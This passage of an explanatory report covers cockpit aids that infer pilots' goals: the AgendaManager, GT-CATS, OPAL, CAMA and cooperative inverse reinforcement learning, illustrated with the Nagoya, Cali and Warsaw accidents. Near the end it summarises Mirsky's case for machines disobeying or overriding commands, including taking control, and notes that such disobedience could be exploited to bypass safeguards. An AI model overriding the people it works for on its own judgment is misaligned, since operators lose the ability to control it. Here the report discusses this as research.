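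EICAS cannot detect goal conflicts, so the experiment essentially compared having an alert with having none, and a difference was unsurprising. A harder test would have compared the AgendaManager with a second pilot who checked each setting, as airline crews are supposed to do. The simulator had room for only one pilot, which may have made the 70% lower than it would be in an airliner. But the researchers had taught the pilots that same day to look for planted conflicts, so they were probably more alert to them than a crew at the end of a long flight.

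The experimenter also helped the aid by entering by hand the 5 to 10% of spoken goals that the recogniser missed. Without this help, the program would have had no goal to compare with the autopilot's setting in those cases, unless the pilot had repeated the readback. If misses were as common among the planted conflicts as elsewhere, the aid alone would have flagged about 90 to 95% of those conflicts, which would still have been useful.

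Funk and Braune acknowledged that the simulator was crude and that the pilots may have had too little training, because they were still improving between the two flights. The group wanted to repeat the evaluation in a full simulator with more realistic scenarios.

### Would it have caught Nagoya and Cali?

The version that the pilots tested would not have caught either conflict, because it recognised only spoken altitudes, speeds and headings.

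At Nagoya, the crew wanted to continue the landing. They had no reason to restate this to the controller when the first officer touched the go lever, and "Disengage it" is not a readback. The aid would have needed to store "land" as a goal when the crew accepted their landing clearance, keep that goal until somebody cancelled it, and treat go-around mode as conflicting with it.

Such a rule would also produce false alerts. Pilots learn to fly the aircraft first and talk to the controller later, so in an intentional go-around they change the mode before they announce it. The aid would then report a conflict at one of the busiest moments of the flight, even though the crew intended to climb and the autopilot was set to do so.

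The Nagoya crew would not have learned much from an alert that only named the mode, since the captain read the mode aloud twice. An alert that the autopilots were engaged and climbing could have helped more, because he may not have known this. But a passive message might well have come too late. In the experiment, pilots with the aid took an average of 35 seconds to resolve a conflict. At Nagoya, the stabilizer reached its limit within 32 seconds of the first officer's touching the lever, and within 19 seconds of the autopilots' engagement. The comparison is rough because the experiment's conflicts were different.

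Cali is a better case for the AgendaManager. The captain had said "Rozo" over the radio, and almost four minutes remained after the computer began guiding the aircraft towards Romeo. The group's design included waypoints as well as altitudes, speeds and headings, and the program could read the active waypoint from the flight management computer. To catch this error, it would also have needed:

- a vocabulary that included the names of the local beacons;
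- a rule that a pilot's request becomes a goal once the controller approves it, because the captain had requested Rozo himself;
- a way of matching beacons by their positions, because a program that looked up Rozo by the letter on the chart would have found Romeo too.

The crew would have known what was wrong if they had seen a message that the computer was flying the plane to Romeo when they wanted Rozo. They had other problems, though, so the message might not have saved the flight.

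The same method would have failed at Strasbourg. The captain stated the 3.3-degree slope in his briefing to the first officer, and no controller had assigned it, so it would not have appeared in a readback.

### What became of the project

In 1999 Funk and Braune wrote that the AgendaManager "remains a research tool" and that they were not developing it for any real aircraft. They suggested using it in experiments to measure how pilots managed their tasks, to show student pilots their mistakes, and eventually to help people who fly alone in cloud. By then the group had returned to studying how pilots manage their own tasks.

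Hoover and Funk (2005), in *Experimental Analysis of Task Prioritization Training*, gave some student pilots a course in managing tasks. Their prioritisation errors fell by 54% between two simulated flights, while those of a control group rose by 9%. Toma and Funk (2015), in *Modeling Task Prioritization Behaivors*, found in a simulator study that the priority pilots gave a task was related to how important, urgent and noticeable it seemed to them.

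### Similar checks on the ground

Air traffic control has since adopted the AgendaManager's main comparison. Many aircraft now carry transponders that send the altitude selected on the pilots' panel to the ground, so controllers can compare it with the altitude they cleared the aircraft to.

Riley (2008) reports that the British air traffic service NATS had introduced this at its Manchester centre and its London terminal control room, and that it had a very positive effect on level busts, in which an aircraft departs from its assigned altitude. Bezzina's 2010 article for controllers, *Another tool in the kit*, describes an example almost identical to Funk's. A controller clears an aircraft to about 8,000 feet, and the pilot reads this back correctly but selects 6,000. The controller sees the wrong selection while the aircraft is still passing 10,000 feet and asks the pilot to check it.

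Bezzina found that only two or three European air traffic services were displaying the selected altitude at that time, and all of them reported a significant fall in level busts, in some cases by around 25%. These are the services' own comparisons of before and after the change, so other safety measures may have contributed. But they come from real traffic, in which the AgendaManager was never used.

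In those examples the controller had to notice the difference. *Downlink of Pilot Selected Levels* (2019), by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, reports that several control centres had an automatic alert for it by then. The computer compares the altitude the pilot selected with the cleared altitude the controller entered. This needs no speech recognition, and it can also catch the error when a pilot mishears a clearance and the controller misses the incorrect readback.

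The ground check depends on what the controller enters, and the controller still has to call the crew. The aircraft also may not go to the selected altitude if the pilot is flying by hand or has set the altimeter incorrectly. Erroneous radar messages can trigger false alarms too, and ICAO's *Analysis of False SFL Mismatch Alarm in ATM Automation System* describes a few at Chengdu, in China.

Over the North Atlantic, a similar check looks for route errors, the kind made at Cali. According to OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks Crew Confusion and Errors*, a computer at the control centre in Gander, Canada, compares the route each aircraft has been cleared to fly with the position and intentions the aircraft reports by data link, and alerts a controller if they differ. This works without radar, which Cali lacked. The European ATM Master Plan also provides for showing controllers any difference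 between the path an aircraft's computer predicts and the path they have planned for it.

Crews still make such errors. In 2025, the agency that monitors North Atlantic traffic counted 475 lateral errors, including cases where aircraft had strayed sideways from their routes or were about to. That was 71% more than the year before. OPSGROUP links the problem to crews misunderstanding route clearances sent as text. They may mistake a new route for permission to fly straight to a point, or assume it is the one they originally filed.

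Funk and Braune expected text clearances to make the AgendaManager more practical, because a computer can read them without recognising speech. American controllers now send route changes as text, and pilots can load them into the flight management computer without retyping them. The crew still has to make the comparison in the cockpit. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) reminds pilots to check each loaded route on the computer and the navigation display, and to call the controller if anything does not match.

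## Can a machine infer goals that the crew has not stated?

The version of the AgendaManager that airline pilots tested depended on goals the pilot had said aloud. Intent inference instead tries to work out a person's goals from their actions and the situation. Researchers have built such programs for cockpits since the 1980s. In a simulator, one of them correctly explained about four-fifths of what airline pilots did, but it already had their flight plan and clearances. At Nagoya, a machine would have had to tell an accidental action from a deliberate one, which is harder, and there is much less evidence that a program can do it.

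### Matching actions to scripts

The simplest method gives the program a script for each goal, a loosely ordered list of the actions that would achieve it. When the pilot does something, the program looks for a script that explains the action.

*GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) describes an early aid of this kind by Hammer, Rouse and Rouse. It tracked the pilots' progress through their procedures, dimmed each completed step on a display, and identified missed steps and actions that were not part of any procedure. In simulator data from four two-person crews, covering one normal flight and two with emergencies, the aid virtually eliminated procedural errors compared with paper checklists.

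Cha and Funk (1997), in *Communicating pilot goals to an intelligent cockpit aiding system*, used scripts to recognise goals for the AgendaManager. Their program combined the pilot's control movements with the state of the aircraft, standard procedures and any goals the pilot had already spoken. Funk's project report includes their script for speed, which dealt with a forward push on the thrust levers roughly as follows:

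1. If the aircraft has not taken off, the goal is to reach takeoff speed.
2. If it is flying and the pilot has stated a target speed, the goal is that speed.
3. If it is flying and the pilot has stated no target, the goal is simply to go faster.

If an action matched no script, the program sounded an alert. The pilot then had to correct the action or state the goal.

Ten private pilots took part in the Eugene-to-Portland trial, and the analysis covered eight of them. Cha and Funk estimated, with 95% confidence, that the program recognised at least 99% of the goals it had to infer, compared with 87% of spoken goals at the first attempt. The estimate for both methods together was at least 93%.

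Inference did better than speech recognition here, but its task was easier. The pilots flew by hand and controlled only altitude, heading and speed, so few actions had more than one plausible purpose. The second rule relies on a goal the pilot has already stated, and the third does little more than describe the action. Cha and Funk attributed the high accuracy largely to the simple scripts and scenarios, and thought that real aircraft would need a more robust method.

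### Plan-and-goal graphs

A script is little help once a pilot abandons the procedure it describes. Rouse and Geddes, who worked on aids for military pilots, used a graph of plans and goals that could also handle a change of plan. Each goal links to the plans that could achieve it. Each plan breaks down into smaller goals or, at the lowest level, into single actions. The links have conditions, such as the range of speeds at which a plan is feasible. The graph also records which plans exclude each other, as landing and going around do.

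Their inference program, OPAL, took each action through up to four steps:

1. See whether the action fits a script that is already under way.
2. If not, see whether it supports any other plan the pilot is known to be following.
3. If not, search the rest of the graph for a plan or goal that it could support in the current situation.
4. If there is none, flag the action as a possible error.

The third step lets the program follow a pilot who changes his mind, but it could have led to a wrong inference at Nagoya. Touching the go lever fits no landing script, but it perfectly fits a go-around, which was feasible at 1,070 feet. A program following these steps would probably have treated the touch as a sign of a new plan, because it checks for an error only after failing to find a sensible explanation.

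Geddes first tested OPAL on people running a small process control system. The program interrupted them with yes-or-no questions about their plans and goals, some based on its inferences and others random. People answered yes reliably more often to the questions based on OPAL's inferences, which, according to Callantine and colleagues, confirmed the experiment's main hypothesis. However, doing better than random guesses, even by a wide margin, does not show that the program is accurate enough to use in an aircraft.

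OPAL then became part of the Pilot's Associate, which Lockheed developed for American fighter pilots with military funding. The system used the inferred goals to predict what information and weapons the pilot would need next and to choose displays to match. It also used them to try to classify the pilot's errors and predict their consequences.

### Tracking pilots against a model of correct procedure

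Callantine and colleagues reversed the order of the work. Their program, the Georgia Tech Crew Activity Tracking System (GT-CATS), first predicted what a Boeing 757 or 767 pilot would do and then compared the prediction with what happened:

1. It used the state of the aircraft, the programmed flight plan and the latest clearance to determine what the crew had to do, such as descend to a new altitude.
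2. It selected the mode that a pilot would normally use for this and listed the necessary actions.
3. When the pilot took one of those actions, it counted the action as explained. If an action was overdue, it flagged it as late.
4. When the pilot did something else, it checked whether the action belonged to another mode that would do the same job. If not, it flagged a possible error.

In one test, a controller gave a pilot a new heading, altitude and speed. The program predicted that the pilot would stay in the mode that flies the programmed descent. The pilot instead pressed the button for flight level change, which the program could not explain at first. It then found that flight level change would also achieve the descent, and revised its explanation.

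In the program's log, the revision came 24 seconds after the unexpected button press. At Nagoya the autopilots took only 19 seconds to move the stabilizer to its limit. A designer could make the program revise sooner, but it would then have less information about what the pilot did next.

Ten airline pilots qualified on the 757 and 767 each flew five scenarios on a desktop simulator, using a mouse to operate the controls. They took 2,089 actions in all.

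| Outcome | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Predicted and correctly explained | 51% |
| Not predicted, but correctly explained after revision | 28% |
| Not explained, but explainable with small changes to the model | 13% |
| Not explained because the pilot had made an error | 2% |
| Not explained and in need of further research | 6% |

The researchers concluded that the program could explain 94% of the pilots' actions with minor adjustments. That figure includes the pilots' errors and the 13% of actions that depended on changes the researchers had not tested. The version they ran explained 79%. It predicted 1,107 actions that the pilots took and 317 that they never took, so about one prediction in five did not come true.

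Over a third of the unexplained actions had the same cause. While the flight management computer was steering, some pilots kept turning the heading knob to line up a mark on the map with the planned route. This had no effect on the aircraft's path, but it made the steering easier to monitor. The model did not account for actions meant only to help the pilot see what was going on.

The researchers judged the program's answers by checking which mode the automation was in, so they relied less on expert opinion or the pilots' own accounts. But this only established whether the program had identified the mode a pilot was using. The program took the pilot's larger goal, such as reaching the cleared altitude, from the flight plan and the clearance, so it did not have to infer it.

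The method also suits some kinds of flying better than others. An earlier version did poorly on the Boeing 727, an older airliner, because it represented flying as a series of distinct steps, while the pilots mostly made continuous adjustments to navigate. The first officer at Nagoya was holding the wheel forward, which is closer to a continuous adjustment than to a distinct step.

*An intelligent aid for flight deck procedure performance* (Callantine, 1999) describes a prototype called the "Task Caddy", which used the same kind of tracking to help crews with their procedures.

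### Mistake or change of plan

The central task of two German systems was to determine whether to object or adapt when a pilot departed from the plan. The first, the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), drew on the Pilot's Associate and on Billings's principle that people and machines should know each other's intent. Cha and Funk cite its field trials in the mid-1990s as evidence that speech recognition could pick up stated goals in a real cockpit, which is different from inferring unstated ones.

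The second was the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), for military transport crews. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) explains that CAMA compared the pilot's behaviour with two models, one of correct behaviour, based on handbooks and air traffic rules, and one of the individual pilot's habits. If the pilot's behaviour differed from the models, CAMA used the mission's goals to classify the difference as an error or an intention. It responded to an error with a warning and a proposed correction, and to an intention by changing its own plan to match.

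For example, a pilot who leaves the planned route might be avoiding a missile site or might have misread the map. CAMA had data on known threats, so it could in principle distinguish the two cases. It would have more trouble if the pilot had seen something its sensors had not detected.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew three simulated missions with CAMA in 1997 and 1998. The missions included bad weather, other traffic, missile sites and changes of destination. The pilots said that CAMA increased safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. Their favourable ratings suggest that the assistant did not constantly misread their intentions, but do not show how often it mistook an intention for an error. Flight tests followed in March 2000.

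### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army applied the same ideas to attack and scout helicopters in a five-year, $80 million programme. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how the associate kept a network of tasks that the crew might perform, starting with the planned mission. When sensor data or the pilots' actions made a task active, the associate rearranged the displays, for example by replacing navigation symbols on the map with threat symbols.

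Inference was most useful for events the sensors could not detect, such as small-arms fire. A pilot under fire would swerve, turn the weapons and use the radio in a recognisable pattern, from which the associate could infer that the crew had met an enemy.

The designers also let the crew see and correct the inference. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel displayed the mission phase the associate had inferred and the most important task for each pilot and for the associate. A pilot could press a button to replace a wrong entry. This takes less effort than stating every goal aloud because the pilot only has to correct the machine's errors, but it depends on the pilot noticing them.

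Four two-person crews tested the system in a full simulator. Each flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions, half with the associate and half with the same advanced equipment but no associate. Inference worked for only one task, responding to contact with the enemy. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), the pilots gave an average of 4.15 for how often the associate recognised this task when it should have. They gave 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it recognised the task when they meant to carry on past the threat.

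These are the pilots' impressions rather than counts, and a single task is a small test of intent inference. The pilots found the buttons useful, and all eight left the display management on throughout their full missions, although they could have switched it off. Their average workload score was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, but the associate included several planning aids, so the difference cannot be attributed to intent inference alone.

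### The go lever at Nagoya as a problem in probability

OPAL and GT-CATS mostly checked whether an action fitted a plan. An accidental touch on the go lever fits the wrong plan perfectly, so a program also needs to estimate the chance that the touch was accidental. It can do this with Bayes' theorem. The program starts with the odds of one goal against another. After each observation, it multiplies those odds by the chance of the observation under the first goal divided by its chance under the second.

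The probabilities in this example are illustrative and do not come from accident data. Before anything unusual happens, there is a 95% chance that the crew wants to land and a 5% chance that it wants to go around. The program then observes three things. The last two columns give the probability that the crew wants to land. The first of these assumes that a crew that wants to land has a 0.001 chance of touching the lever by accident, and the second assumes a 0.01 chance.

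| Observation | Chance if landing | Chance if going around | "Land" (0.001) | "Land" (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 95% | 95% |
| Go lever triggered | 0.001 or 0.01 | 0.9 | 2% | 17% |
| Sustained push on the wheel | 0.5 | 0.01 | 51% | 91% |
| Aircraft kept in landing configuration | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

With the lower accident rate, the starting odds are 19 to 1 in favour of landing. The lever is 900 times as likely to move if the crew wants to go around, so its movement lowers the odds to about 1 to 47. The push is 50 times as likely if the crew wants to land, and keeping the landing configuration is 9 times as likely. The final odds are therefore 19 × 50 × 9 ÷ 900, or 9.5 to 1 in favour of landing.

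The program could therefore recover from the misleading first clue, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of accidents. After the push, the probability of "land" is 51% with one rate and 91% with the other. Designers would rarely have good data for this rate. The French commission's estimate of how often crews confused descent modes is an exception.

The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent once the goal is known. If the crew wants to go around, for example, a push on the wheel should make it no more or less likely that the flaps and landing gear stay down. That is doubtful, because a steep climb at the start of a go-around may both prompt the push and keep the crew too busy to change the configuration quickly. The program would then treat two effects of the same climb as independent evidence of the crew's goal.

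A crew that wants to go around may also push the wheel to make the climb less steep, as the Interflug crew did at Moscow. If the chance of a push during a go-around is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the final probability of "land" in the first version falls from 90% to 49%. The example also includes only two goals, so it leaves out "go around, but less steeply".

It also treats the crew as one person. Bell and Wise (2001), in *Crew intent-inference*, proposed using each person's actions to infer the team's goals, and using those goals to predict what each person would do. At Nagoya, the captain's spoken instructions would have been much better evidence of what the crew wanted than the push alone, if a machine could have understood them.

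### Calculating the chances from a plan

Inverse planning, a later formal method, offers a better source for some of these numbers. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed it to explain how people understand each other's actions. The program models how someone would plan to reach each goal, and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goal well. A common version makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(−βC), where C measures how poorly the action serves the goal and β measures how reliably the person chooses the action with the lowest C.

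Suppose a pilot above the glide path can either push the wheel or leave it alone. For a pilot who wants to land, the penalty is 0 for pushing and 2 for leaving it alone. For one who wants to go around, the penalty is 4 for pushing and 0 for leaving it alone. If β is 1, the chance of a push is 88% for the first pilot and about 2% for the second, so a push is 49 times as likely from a pilot who wants to land. If β is 0.5, because the pilot is tired or the controls are confusing, a push is only about 6 times as likely. These penalties are again illustrative, but a real program could calculate them from the aircraft's predicted path.

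The advantage is that the chances change with the situation. A planner that included the danger of a stall would rate pushing the wheel as reasonable during the steep climb at Moscow, even for a crew that wanted to go around. The designer would not have to script that case in advance.

Inverse planning helps less with the go-around lever at Nagoya. The first officer triggered it by accident, so no plan explains the action, and the program still needs a separate estimate of how often pilots make such mistakes.

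A program that infers a pilot's goals also has to allow for what the pilot believes. The Strasbourg captain probably believed that the aircraft was in flight path angle mode. A program that assumed he knew the real mode would infer that he wanted to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. A better program would also consider that he wanted a normal approach and had misread the mode. Since a normal descent there was about 800 feet per minute, this explanation would be far more likely, and the program could infer it without hearing the captain's briefing.

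### Learning the objective while helping

In these methods the program watches and draws conclusions. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a framework in which it also acts. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out a person's objective from his or her behaviour, on the assumption that the person is simply pursuing that objective well. The cooperative version treats the person and the machine as two players in a game with these rules:

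- Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's objective.
- Only the person knows that objective. The machine starts with a probability for each possibility.
- Both can act, and the machine updates its probabilities as it watches what the person does.

The machine does best by helping the person achieve an objective, but it is unsure what that objective is, so it can have a reason to wait, ask or try something harmless first. The person can have a reason to show their goal more clearly than the task alone requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best way to teach the machine may differ from the best way to do the task alone.

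A simplified calculation shows how this could affect a cockpit. Suppose that acting on the wrong goal carries a penalty of 100 points, while asking the pilot carries a penalty of 5 and always produces the right answer. With the lower accident rate in the Nagoya example, the probability of "land" is 2% after the lever moves. Continuing the go-around has an expected penalty of about 2, which is less than 5, so the machine does not ask. After the push, either guess has an expected penalty of about 50, so the machine asks. With the higher accident rate, the expected penalty for continuing is already 17 when the lever moves, so the machine asks at once.

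The framework assumes that the person knows the objective, but a flight crew may be undecided, or its two members may want different things. The machine also needs a reasonable model of how people act on their objectives, so it still depends on the error rates that were hard to supply for Nagoya. Finding the best strategy takes a lot of computation unless the problem is small.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

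Recent cockpit projects have tackled easier problems than inferring a goal. Stanford (2026) tested an AI "copilot" with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It finds relevant information for pilots during an emergency, much like a very advanced search function, and can do this without estimating what the pilot is trying to achieve. According to FlightGlobal, 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 with and without it so researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. The team used a simulator for cascading failures too dangerous to try in the air.

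Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, avoided the need to infer goals by building in ones that every airline crew has, including safety, compliance with the rules, passenger comfort and keeping to the schedule. After a failure or a change in the weather, the displays show which airspace and airports the aircraft can still use, and the pilot chooses among them. In an experiment with 32 airline pilots and four scenarios, the pilots made better-informed decisions with these displays, but not necessarily faster ones. Some avoided an airport or area because of its colour on the display, without fully understanding what was wrong with it.

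Outside aviation, researchers have begun to scale the 2016 framework to larger problems. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant called AssistanceZero to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals they had. The assistant predicted the person's actions and planned under uncertainty, and it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish. This is much stronger evidence that a machine can help with an unstated goal than the single task in the Army's helicopter test, but a flight crew may not have as much time as a Minecraft player to correct the assistant's mistakes.

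## What can go wrong when a machine relies on its model of the crew's goals?

A crew can correct a machine's mistake only if the design allows it. On 14 September 1993, the pilots of Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed an Airbus A320 on a wet runway at Warsaw, selected full reverse thrust and pressed the brakes, and for several seconds neither worked. The aircraft's computers were determining whether it had landed, which should be much easier than inferring what the crew wanted, and the crew had no way to overrule them.

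### Nine seconds at Warsaw

Other crews had reported sudden changes of wind on the approach, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual allowed. A storm front was crossing the airport. The tower's last wind report showed no tailwind, but the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots, above its limit of 10.

The pilot had banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right main wheels touched 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left ones did not take the aircraft's weight until nine seconds and 755 metres later. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the A320 released two of its braking devices only under these conditions:

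- **Ground spoilers**, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main shock absorber, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.
- **Thrust reversers** needed both shock absorbers to be compressed, whatever the wheel speed.

The wheel brakes could work only once a separate condition based on wheel speed was met. The report describes this condition in two different ways. The brakes began to work about four seconds after the left wheels settled. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

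The conditions were meant to prevent accidents like the one in May 1991, when a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand and all 223 people on board died. The sensors at Warsaw correctly detected that the left wheels were not yet carrying enough weight, although the pilots thought both sides were down. The fault was in the rule that used this measurement to decide whether to allow braking. It did not account for an aircraft rolling fast on one side, on a runway where water may have kept the wheels from spinning up.

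An override might not have prevented the accident. The investigators calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. The pilots had selected full reverse about five seconds before the left wheels settled. Braking five seconds earlier, at the average deceleration the aircraft later achieved (about 2.1 metres per second squared), would have saved roughly 200 metres. The A320 would probably still have run off the end, but much more slowly. The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and listed the braking logic as a factor that affected the crew's actions. They recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

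A model of the crew's goals would face a harder version of the same problem, because no sensor can measure an intention directly the way a shock absorber measures weight on the wheels. If the machine withholds a function until it has inferred the right goal, and it infers the wrong one, the crew must override the machine or wait.

The accident also gives some support to goal modelling. Once the crew had selected full reverse and pressed the brakes, there was little doubt that they meant to stop. Software that took those actions into account might have released the spoilers and reversers sooner.

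### Wrong inferences and false alarms

Even in a desktop simulator, GT-CATS left about a fifth of the pilots' actions unexplained. An aid that makes such errors can still be useful if they do little harm, since a pilot can ignore a wrong message. But pilots who see many wrong messages may start to ignore the right ones too.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a program is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that crews enter a wrong target once in every 1,000 changes, and that a program catches 99% of these errors but also objects to 1% of correct entries. In 100,000 changes, it would give 99 genuine alerts and 999 false ones, so only 9% would be genuine. To make half of them genuine, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The same problem affects any check for rare errors.

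One remedy is to have the machine check only things that need little interpretation, such as whether the altitude a pilot read back matches the one on the panel. Another is to let it learn when a pilot wants an alert. Neogi and colleagues describe NASA-funded research, led by Collins Aerospace, in which a program learned a pilot's preferences for alerts about position errors while landing an electric air taxi. False alarms fell when the program could learn different tolerances for different phases of flight.

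However, a script played the pilot who trained the program, and real pilots are less consistent. The learned preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials, but their final values depended on the starting values. Neogi and colleagues say that deciding when to stop such training is "more an art than a science".

Checking also takes effort. In a simulation of drones delivering cookies, researchers at Pennsylvania State University gave one drone a battery too worn to finish its flight. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on which team member had the information and when they checked it, and monitoring increased everyone's workload.

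### A second model to keep track of

Pilots already have trouble keeping track of modes. A machine that adapts to inferred goals adds another hidden setting, its current estimate of what the crew wants. If that estimate switches from "land" to "go around", the machine may start behaving differently, which is another indirect mode change for the crew. This change may be harder to predict than an ordinary one, which follows a fixed rule that a pilot can learn.

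Displaying the machine's estimate of the crew's goals, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did, helps only if pilots look at it. Pilots who miss mode changes on the annunciator would probably also miss some changes to the estimate.

A safer design uses the estimate only for messages, as the AgendaManager did with stated goals. The autopilot then behaves the same whatever the aid has inferred, so the pilot needs to know the estimate only when an alert appears.

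### Crews who change their minds or disagree

At Nagoya, the captain gave up the landing eight seconds after taking control. A program that had been collecting evidence that the crew intended to land could have assigned that goal its highest probability yet just as the captain abandoned it.

A designer can make the program give less weight to older evidence of the crew's goal. If a crew under pressure has a 1% chance each second of changing its goal, the chance that it still has the same goal a minute later is only 55%. But a program that discounts evidence quickly will also react more to a single stray action, such as an accidental touch on a lever. The program can avoid this trade-off by asking the crew, if they have time to answer.

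When pilots disagree, it is unclear whose goal the machine should follow. At Warsaw, the captain in the left seat was flying the aircraft as part of a test after 90 days without flying. The captain in the right seat was the examiner and was in command. The investigators thought the examiner had given the captain he was testing too much independence.

Following the pilot in command would match that pilot's legal responsibility, but most of the evidence about the crew's goals comes from the pilot at the controls. A program could instead keep a separate record of each pilot's goals and tell both pilots when the records differ, without choosing between them. This would have made no difference at Warsaw, where both captains had agreed to land.

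### Letting the operator choose a play

An operator can also tell the machine the goal directly. *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA presentation by Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), lists "Minimized Intent Inferencing" among its principles. Instead of leaving the automation to infer the goal, the operator chooses a "play", a stored plan for achieving a goal that sets out what the automation and the operator will each do. The operator and the automation can work out the details in a quiet period, and the operator can then call the play quickly when things get busy.

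The researchers tested this at a simulated ground station, where each participant monitored 30 aircraft. Participants alerted pilots who strayed from their path or failed to act on a warning, and rerouted flights because of weather, equipment failures or medical emergencies. The software ranked airports for a diversion and explained its reasons. Participants could move sliders to change the weight it gave to factors such as safety, time and medical care.

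The average workload rating was 1.7 with the plays and other new tools and 2.3 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The participants strongly preferred the new tools, rating them 8.5 out of 9. One said that without them, they had sometimes forgotten the paper checklist when very busy. However, there were too many announcements, voice control worked badly, and participants did not always understand the goal of a play.

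This is only modest support for plays. The tools also included the explanations and sliders, so it is unclear how much the plays contributed, and the experiment did not compare them with a system that inferred goals. Minimising inference is a reasonable design principle, but this experiment does not show that it works better than inferring goals.

Plays also have some of the weaknesses of modes. One movement of the go lever at Nagoya called up the thrust and guidance for a go-around, much as a play would, and the first officer triggered it by accident. With delegation, the machine doesn't have to infer the pilot's goal, but the pilot can still make a slip. A play therefore needs a clear confirmation of what it will do and an easy way to cancel it. Lachter and colleagues also concluded that their plays needed branches for different circumstances and more flexible roles.

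Designers can combine the two methods. Once a pilot has chosen a play, a machine can compare later actions with the stated goal and report a mismatch, as the AgendaManager did with readbacks.

### Warning, asking, refusing and acting

How sure a machine needs to be depends on what it does with its conclusion. Let p be the probability that it is right about a conflict, M the harm that a correct intervention prevents, and F the harm that a mistaken one causes. Intervening is worthwhile when the expected harm prevented, p × M, exceeds the expected harm caused, (1 − p) × F, so p must be greater than F ÷ (F + M).

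The table uses illustrative values of F, with M set at 100.

| Response | What a mistake costs | F | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A distraction, and less trust in the next warning | 1 | 1% |
| Ask | Time and attention, perhaps at a busy moment | 5 | 5% |
| Refuse | The crew cannot use something it needs, as at Warsaw | 100 | 50% |
| Act | The crew has to fight the aircraft, as on the 737 MAX | 300 | 75% |

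By this calculation, even a warning system whose alerts are genuine only 9% of the time could be worthwhile. But F falls below 1 if the crew stops believing the warnings. The calculation also assumes that every correct intervention works, but a busy crew may overlook a warning. A system that asks the crew a question needs a safe default in case nobody answers, and Lachter and colleagues note that two-way discussion may not suit urgent situations.

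Refusing a command can be dangerous, even though doing nothing may look cautious. At Warsaw, the aircraft was using up about 80 metres of runway every second while its braking devices stayed locked. An override reduces the harm from a mistaken refusal, but it also lets a mistaken crew cancel a correct one.

### When the crew's goal is mistaken

The Warsaw crew needed brakes because they had continued a landing they should have abandoned. Investigators found that a go-around was justified and still feasible. A machine that fully shared the crew's goal would have helped them complete that landing.

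Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. The paper uses a five-step procedure that Mirsky developed with Peter Stone. It could have applied to the last minute at Cali, when the captain suggested flying straight to Rozo:

1. **Global objectives.** Keep the aircraft clear of the ground.
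2. **Local objectives.** The crew wants to reach Rozo.
3. **Plan recognition.** They intend to turn directly towards it while still descending.
4. **Consistency check.** That path leads into the mountains.
5. **Mediation.** Propose climbing first, ask the crew what they intend or, if necessary, override the command.

A terrain warning system does not need all of these steps, but a machine with an accurate model of the crew's goal could warn the pilots earlier, before the aircraft has turned, and suggest another way to reach Rozo.

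Mirsky allows more disobedience as a machine's autonomy increases. A machine with little autonomy can make unrequested suggestions. One with more can ignore a command, like a dog that refuses to cross the road, or briefly take control, like a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle. Mirsky finds examples of machines taking control mainly in navigation, which has clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable sensor data. Flying often meets these conditions, but on the 737 MAX the software acted on false data from a single sensor.

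Mirsky also warns that disobedience can reduce trust even when it leads to a better outcome, and that it makes responsibility harder to assign. Someone could also exploit a machine's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. Mirsky therefore recommends starting in controlled settings, with machines whose objectives fully match their users', clear limits on what they may do, and human designers in ultimate control. The argument is conceptual, and Mirsky does not test it in an experiment.

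Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, suggests letting someone outside the dispute settle a conflict between a human and a machine. An airline dispatcher might do this when a crew is choosing a diversion airport, but it would be too slow for a struggle over the controls like the one at Nagoya.

A machine has the strongest case for opposing a crew when it can measure the danger without inferring the crew's goals. At Warsaw, the pilots' displays showed a tailwind above a published limit. A computer could have combined the tailwind with the ground speed and the remaining runway to recommend a go-around before touchdown. That evidence would have justified a strong warning, but not starting a go-around against the crew's wishes, because they might have pushed against it as the Nagoya crew did.

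### When shared priorities increase trust

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found, in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, that whether a robot earned more trust by adopting its user's priorities depended on the level of risk. In their task, a person searches a series of sites for threats. A robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which is safer but slower, and the person decides.

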